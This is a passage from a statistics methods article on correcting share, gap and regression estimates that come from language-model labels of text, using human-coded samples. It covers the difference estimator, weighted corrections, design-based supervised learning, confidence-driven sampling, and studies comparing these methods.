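The first average is precise because it uses every text, but it contains the model's bias. The second average estimates that bias and removes it. The result is right on average however poor the model is, because the two averages of m cancel out and leave the average human label. Survey statisticians have long used this calculation, which they call the "difference estimator".

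The standard error is approximately

√(variance of (h − m) / n + variance of m / N),

compared with √(variance of h / n) for the human codes alone. Since N is usually much larger than n, the first term matters most. The correction therefore helps when h − m varies less than h does, which means that the model has to be right most of the time. For yes-or-no labels, a formula in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* implies that the variance of h − m is the share of texts the model mislabels minus the square of its bias.

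As in any final test, the human-coded texts must be ones the researcher did not use to choose the model or prompt. Otherwise, the correction will tend to be too small.

### The two-group example, corrected

In the example of two groups discussing a policy, 5,500 posts passed the search and the filter, and the model labelled 32.7% of them as opposed. Suppose people code a random 500 of these posts. On average, they will find 33.5 opposed posts that the model missed and 16 that it wrongly labelled as opposed. The model's count in the sample is therefore 17.5 posts too low, or 3.5 percentage points. Adding this to 32.7% gives 36.2%, the true share among the 5,500 posts.

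The model mislabels 9.9% of the posts, so the standard error is √(0.098/500 + 0.220/5,500), or about 1.5 points. The 500 human codes alone would also give 36.2% on average, but with a standard error of 2.1 points. Reducing that to 1.5 points with human coding alone would take about 980 coded posts.

Among all 10,000 relevant posts, 40% are opposed. The corrected estimate's 95% interval, 33.2% to 39.2%, excludes that figure. The interval from the human codes alone, 32.0% to 40.4%, includes it only because it is wider. The correction accounts for errors in the labels but not for relevant posts that the search missed or the filter rejected. Coding a sample of the rejected posts could raise the estimate to 36.7%, the share among the relevant posts that the search found. The search missed the other 4,000 relevant posts, so coding more of the retrieved posts would not make up for their absence.

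Comparing the groups requires a separate correction for each, because adding 3.5 points to both would leave the gap at 7 points, when the true gap is 20. If people instead code 250 posts from each group, they will find on average that the model's figure is 0.5 points too high for group A and 12.5 points too low for group B. The corrected shares are then 30% and 50%, a gap of 20 points. The standard error of this gap is about 3.3 points, compared with 4.3 when it is estimated from the human codes alone.

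### How much the model's labels add

When a class is rare, the correction can make the estimate less precise. For example, if only 1% of pairs are similar, most of the pairs flagged by the model that compared reviewers' comments in the first section are mistakes, and the corrected estimate has a standard error about 1.8 times as large as an estimate from the human codes alone.

Researchers can avoid this by giving the model's labels a weight, λ, between 0 and 1. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) presents the weighted version as the human average plus an adjustment:

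corrected share = average of h over the coded texts + λ × (average of m over all texts − average of m over the coded texts).

If the coded sample happens to contain unusually many posts that the model calls hostile, it probably contains too many hostile posts, and the adjustment lowers the estimate. The adjustment can be given a weight, where 0 ignores the model and 1 gives the original formula. The best weight is roughly the covariance of h and m divided by the variance of m, both of which the researcher can estimate from the coded texts. For the rare pairs, the best weight is about 0.21, and 500 human codes then give about as much precision as 610 would without the model.

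With the best weight and a very large archive, n human codes are worth

n / (1 − r²)

codes, where r is the correlation between the human and model labels. For yes-or-no labels, r is close to Cohen's kappa as long as people and the model flag similar shares of the texts. At a kappa of 0.5, 500 codes are worth about 670. At 0.7 they are worth about 980, and at 0.9 about 2,600. A very good model can therefore save most of the coding, but a mediocre one saves little.

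According to *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), a study using this weight has at least as much statistical power as one using the human codes alone, provided the samples are large. This is less certain with 50 human codes, because the weight is then a rough estimate. The paper also applied the correction to nine common statistical tests in about 3.7 million simulated trials with no real effect. The false positive rate stayed close to its intended level, even when the simulated model was heavily biased.

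### Design-based supervised learning

Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, developed a related method for regressions in which the label is the outcome. A researcher might, for example, relate hostility to a writer's age and party. Design-based supervised learning (DSL) first trains a small program on the human-coded texts to predict the human label from the language model's label and anything else known about the text. Call this prediction g. Every text then gets a corrected outcome,

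g + (R / π) × (h − g),

where R is 1 if people coded the text and 0 if they did not, and π is the chance that the text had of being selected for coding. Finally, the researcher runs the regression on the corrected outcomes. To keep the program from predicting texts it has already seen, the researcher splits the collection into several parts and predicts each part with a program trained on the others.

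A single corrected outcome can fall well outside the range from 0 to 1. In the two-group example, 500 of 5,500 posts are coded, so π is 1/11. Suppose for simplicity that g is the model's label. An uncoded post then keeps its label of 0 or 1. A coded post whose opposition the model missed gets 0 + 11 × 1 = 11, and one that the model wrongly labelled as opposed gets 1 − 11 × 1 = −10. The corrections are multiplied by 11 because each coded post stands for 11 posts. The average over all 5,500 posts is again 36.2%.

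The researcher has to know each text's chance of being chosen for human coding, π, which can vary between texts but must never be zero. A study of a rare class might code half of the posts the model flagged and one in a hundred of the others. The method fails if coders skip unclear posts or add interesting ones, because π is then unknown. Posts that the model refused to label also have to stay in the pool. The researcher can record every refusal as "not hostile", since the human codes will correct the resulting errors along with the others.

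The corrected estimate will still reproduce any mistakes in the human codes and any gaps in the codebook.

Egami and colleagues simulated a regression using uncorrected labels that were 90% accurate. The nominal 95% confidence interval for a coefficient contained the true value only 40% of the time. They also estimated how common various categories were in 17 real datasets, using an older open model and 100 human codes per dataset. The table shows three of the datasets. The typical error is the root mean squared error, in percentage points.

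| Dataset | Model's accuracy | Typical error, model alone | Typical error, human codes alone | Typical error, DSL | 95% intervals containing the truth, model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 78% | 9.2 | 5.0 | 4.3 | 0.6% |
| Emotion | 70% | 2.9 | 3.7 | 3.2 | 67% |
| Toxicity | 57% | 34.9 | 5.0 | 4.9 | 0% |

DSL's intervals contained the true value about 94% to 96% of the time on all three. For toxicity, where the model was barely better than guessing, its labels added almost nothing to the human codes. For emotion, the uncorrected labels were closest to the true value on average, but their intervals were far too narrow. Someone who only wants the best single guess may sometimes do better without a correction, but testing a hypothesis requires intervals that contain the true value at close to their stated rate.

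### Choosing texts by the model's uncertainty

With random sampling, coders spend much of their time on texts that the model has already labelled correctly. Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues (2024), in *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?*, proposed confidence-driven inference, in which people code more of the texts that the model has probably mislabelled. The model labels each text and gives a probability that its label is correct. As human codes come in, the method trains a small program to predict errors from these probabilities. The chance of selecting a text is proportional to the square root of its predicted squared error. The method then divides each observed error by that chance, as in DSL, and also uses the weight λ.

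The method was tested on five questions with GPT-4o's labels and an average of 500 human codes. The gain is how many more human codes, as a percentage, would have given the same precision. The comparison method selected texts at random and gave the model's labels full weight.

| Quantity estimated | Gain, confidence-driven | Gain, random selection and full weight | 90% intervals containing the truth, model alone |
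|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of hedging on perceived politeness | 30% | −17% | 52% |
| Effect of words like "we" on perceived politeness | 319% | −8% | 69% |
| Link between words like "proven" and headlines' concern about global warming | 103% | 14% | 0% |
| Share of left-leaning news articles | 30% | 21% | 2% |
| Share of right-leaning news articles | 64% | 61% | 90% |

GPT-4o's labels matched the human labels more closely for the global warming headlines, with a kappa of 0.57, than for politeness or political leaning. Yet the association estimated from GPT-4o's global warming labels alone was in the wrong direction.

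The two corrections in the table differ in both the weight and how texts are selected, so it is unclear how much of the gains comes from choosing uncertain texts. A weight alone should have prevented most of the losses on politeness. For right-leaning articles, the weight and the selection together were hardly better than plain random selection.

The method also depends on useful confidence scores. If the model is very sure of a label, the text might have, say, only a 1% chance of being selected for human coding. If people do code it and find the label wrong, that error counts 100 times. When a model is often confidently wrong, the estimates will therefore vary widely from sample to sample. Gligorić and colleagues acknowledge that they could then be less precise than estimates from an ordinary random sample of human codes. The weight guarantees that the model's labels do not make the estimate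 less precise for a given sample, but it cannot correct for a poorly chosen sample.

In their tests, higher stated confidence went with higher accuracy, but the models that Casanova and colleagues tested stayed confident even with the wrong definition of toxicity. Selecting part of the sample purely at random is a sensible precaution because it gives every text more than a tiny chance of being coded.

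### Do corrections beat human codes alone?

Baumann and colleagues found that even the best models led to a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time. They also tested 21 remedies that use human codes. These combined three ways of selecting texts (at random, by lowest confidence, or with the sampling method of Gligorić and colleagues) with three ways of using the codes: alone, in place of the model's labels for the same texts, or to correct the estimate. For remedies that used a language model, they also tried three ways of choosing the model.

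Replacing some of the model's labels with human codes worked poorly, leaving false positive rates between 30% and 40%. In the two-group example, replacing 500 labels would move the estimate only from 32.7% to 33.0%, because the other 5,000 would stay the same. With 100 human codes and no model, the false positive rate was about 10%. Confidence-driven inference with the same number of human codes lowered it to about the intended 5%, and DSL also reduced it a lot.

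Corrected estimates missed real effects more often than the uncorrected mixtures did, by up to 60 percentage points. That comparison overstates the problem, because the mixtures report differences too readily and so miss few real ones. With 50 human codes from each group, even a valid test would detect the example's 20-point gap only a little more than half the time.

Correcting model-based estimates with human codes did no better on average than using the human codes alone. With 1,000 human codes, using them without a model gave the best balance between false positives and missed effects, and the overall risk of error fell to about 20%. How the texts for human coding were selected made little difference. Model labels reduced the risk only when there were very few human codes and the model was strong.

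Card calls this a mystery, since in theory a correction should tend to improve on the human codes. He wonders whether a few bad cases distort the average. He also quotes Yang and colleagues' replication of political science papers, which found that DSL usually needed 800 to 1,000 human codes before it helped.

The study's set-up may explain some of this. Baumann and colleagues split tasks with many categories, in one case 48, into separate yes-or-no questions. Many of those categories must have been rare, and a model's labels add least for rare categories. Their datasets were also often small, and they allowed the human sample to cover up to 70% of a dataset. If people have already coded most of the texts, a model's labels for the rest cannot add much. Neither explanation has been tested directly, but both describe conditions quite unlike an archive of a million posts.

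Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues (2025) found better results for the corrections in a direct comparison, *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates*. They ran regressions on four datasets with labels from four models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and measured how close each method came to the coefficients from a fully human-coded dataset. On average, both prediction-powered inference and DSL came closer than the human codes alone, and DSL usually did best. On a misinformation dataset, though, DSL did worse than the human codes alone at every sample size, and the researchers could not find out why. Both methods became unstable with fewer than 200 human codes, so Baumann and colleagues' results with 100 may not hold for larger samples.

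Overall, the evidence supports using corrections to protect against false positives, but not relying on a hundred human codes and a language model to replace a thousand human codes.

### Labels as predictors, and other refinements

The original version of DSL covers only labels used as outcomes. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) deals with labels used as predictors, as in a study of whether hostile posts get more replies. It recommends dividing the texts into cells and having people code samples of both flagged and unflagged texts in each. The coders should not see the outcome, because knowing that a post drew hundreds of replies might make it seem more hostile. In the paper's application, correcting the texts the model had missed removed all of the bias, while correcting its false positives, the only errors that checking flagged texts can find, removed none.

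*Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) finds that keeping the model's probabilities, instead of only its labels, can make a corrected regression noticeably more precise. With labels alone, a post with a 51% probability of being hostile is treated the same as one with a 99% probability.

Other corrections gain precision by assuming more about the errors. One approach described in *This human study did not involve human subjects* predicts the model's error on each text and subtracts it, which works only if those predictions are accurate. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) uses a statistical model of a language model's repeated answers. In simulations with 50 human codes, its intervals were between a quarter and almost a half narrower than those of prediction-powered inference, and just as reliable. But the simulated data followed the statistical model's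 assumptions, and real errors may not. *Revisiting inference after prediction* (2023) found that a correction from 2020 gave invalid results unless very strong assumptions held, such as a perfect prediction model, while prediction-powered inference remained valid.

### Which approach to use

Human codes alone are the best choice when the archive is small or a few hundred codes already answer the question. Fang and colleagues point out that manual coding can be cheaper for small projects once one counts the time spent training researchers and testing prompts. Human codes are also safer when the model agrees poorly with people. A researcher who is unsure can code about 200 random texts and calculate r. If it is below 0.5, the model's labels will improve the estimate less than coding a third more texts by hand would, and it may be simpler to keep coding by hand.

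A smaller classifier trained on the human codes suits a specialised population or an unusual codebook, as with the interviews in Cox's Bazar, where such classifiers beat ChatGPT. It also helps when researchers need a label for each text, for example to choose which posts to read closely, because a corrected average gives no information about any single post. When Egami and colleagues analysed 10,000 bills from the US Congress, a classifier that combined GPT-3's labels with human codes had a lower typical error than DSL, but its confidence intervals were unreliable. Researchers can get valid intervals by correcting the classifier's labels, as they would any other model's, with human codes that were not used to train it.

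Labeling a large archive with a language model and correcting the estimates with human codes makes most sense when the study estimates a share, a gap or a coefficient, the model agrees well with human coders, and the budget covers human coding of at least several hundred randomly chosen items. The study will need more human-coded items if the class is rare or if it compares groups, and a comparison needs enough items from each group.

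Some multilingual studies cannot meet that condition because they lack qualified coders, a problem Zaghouani raises for DSL in particular. A correction estimated from English texts would not help them because it is based on the model's errors in English.
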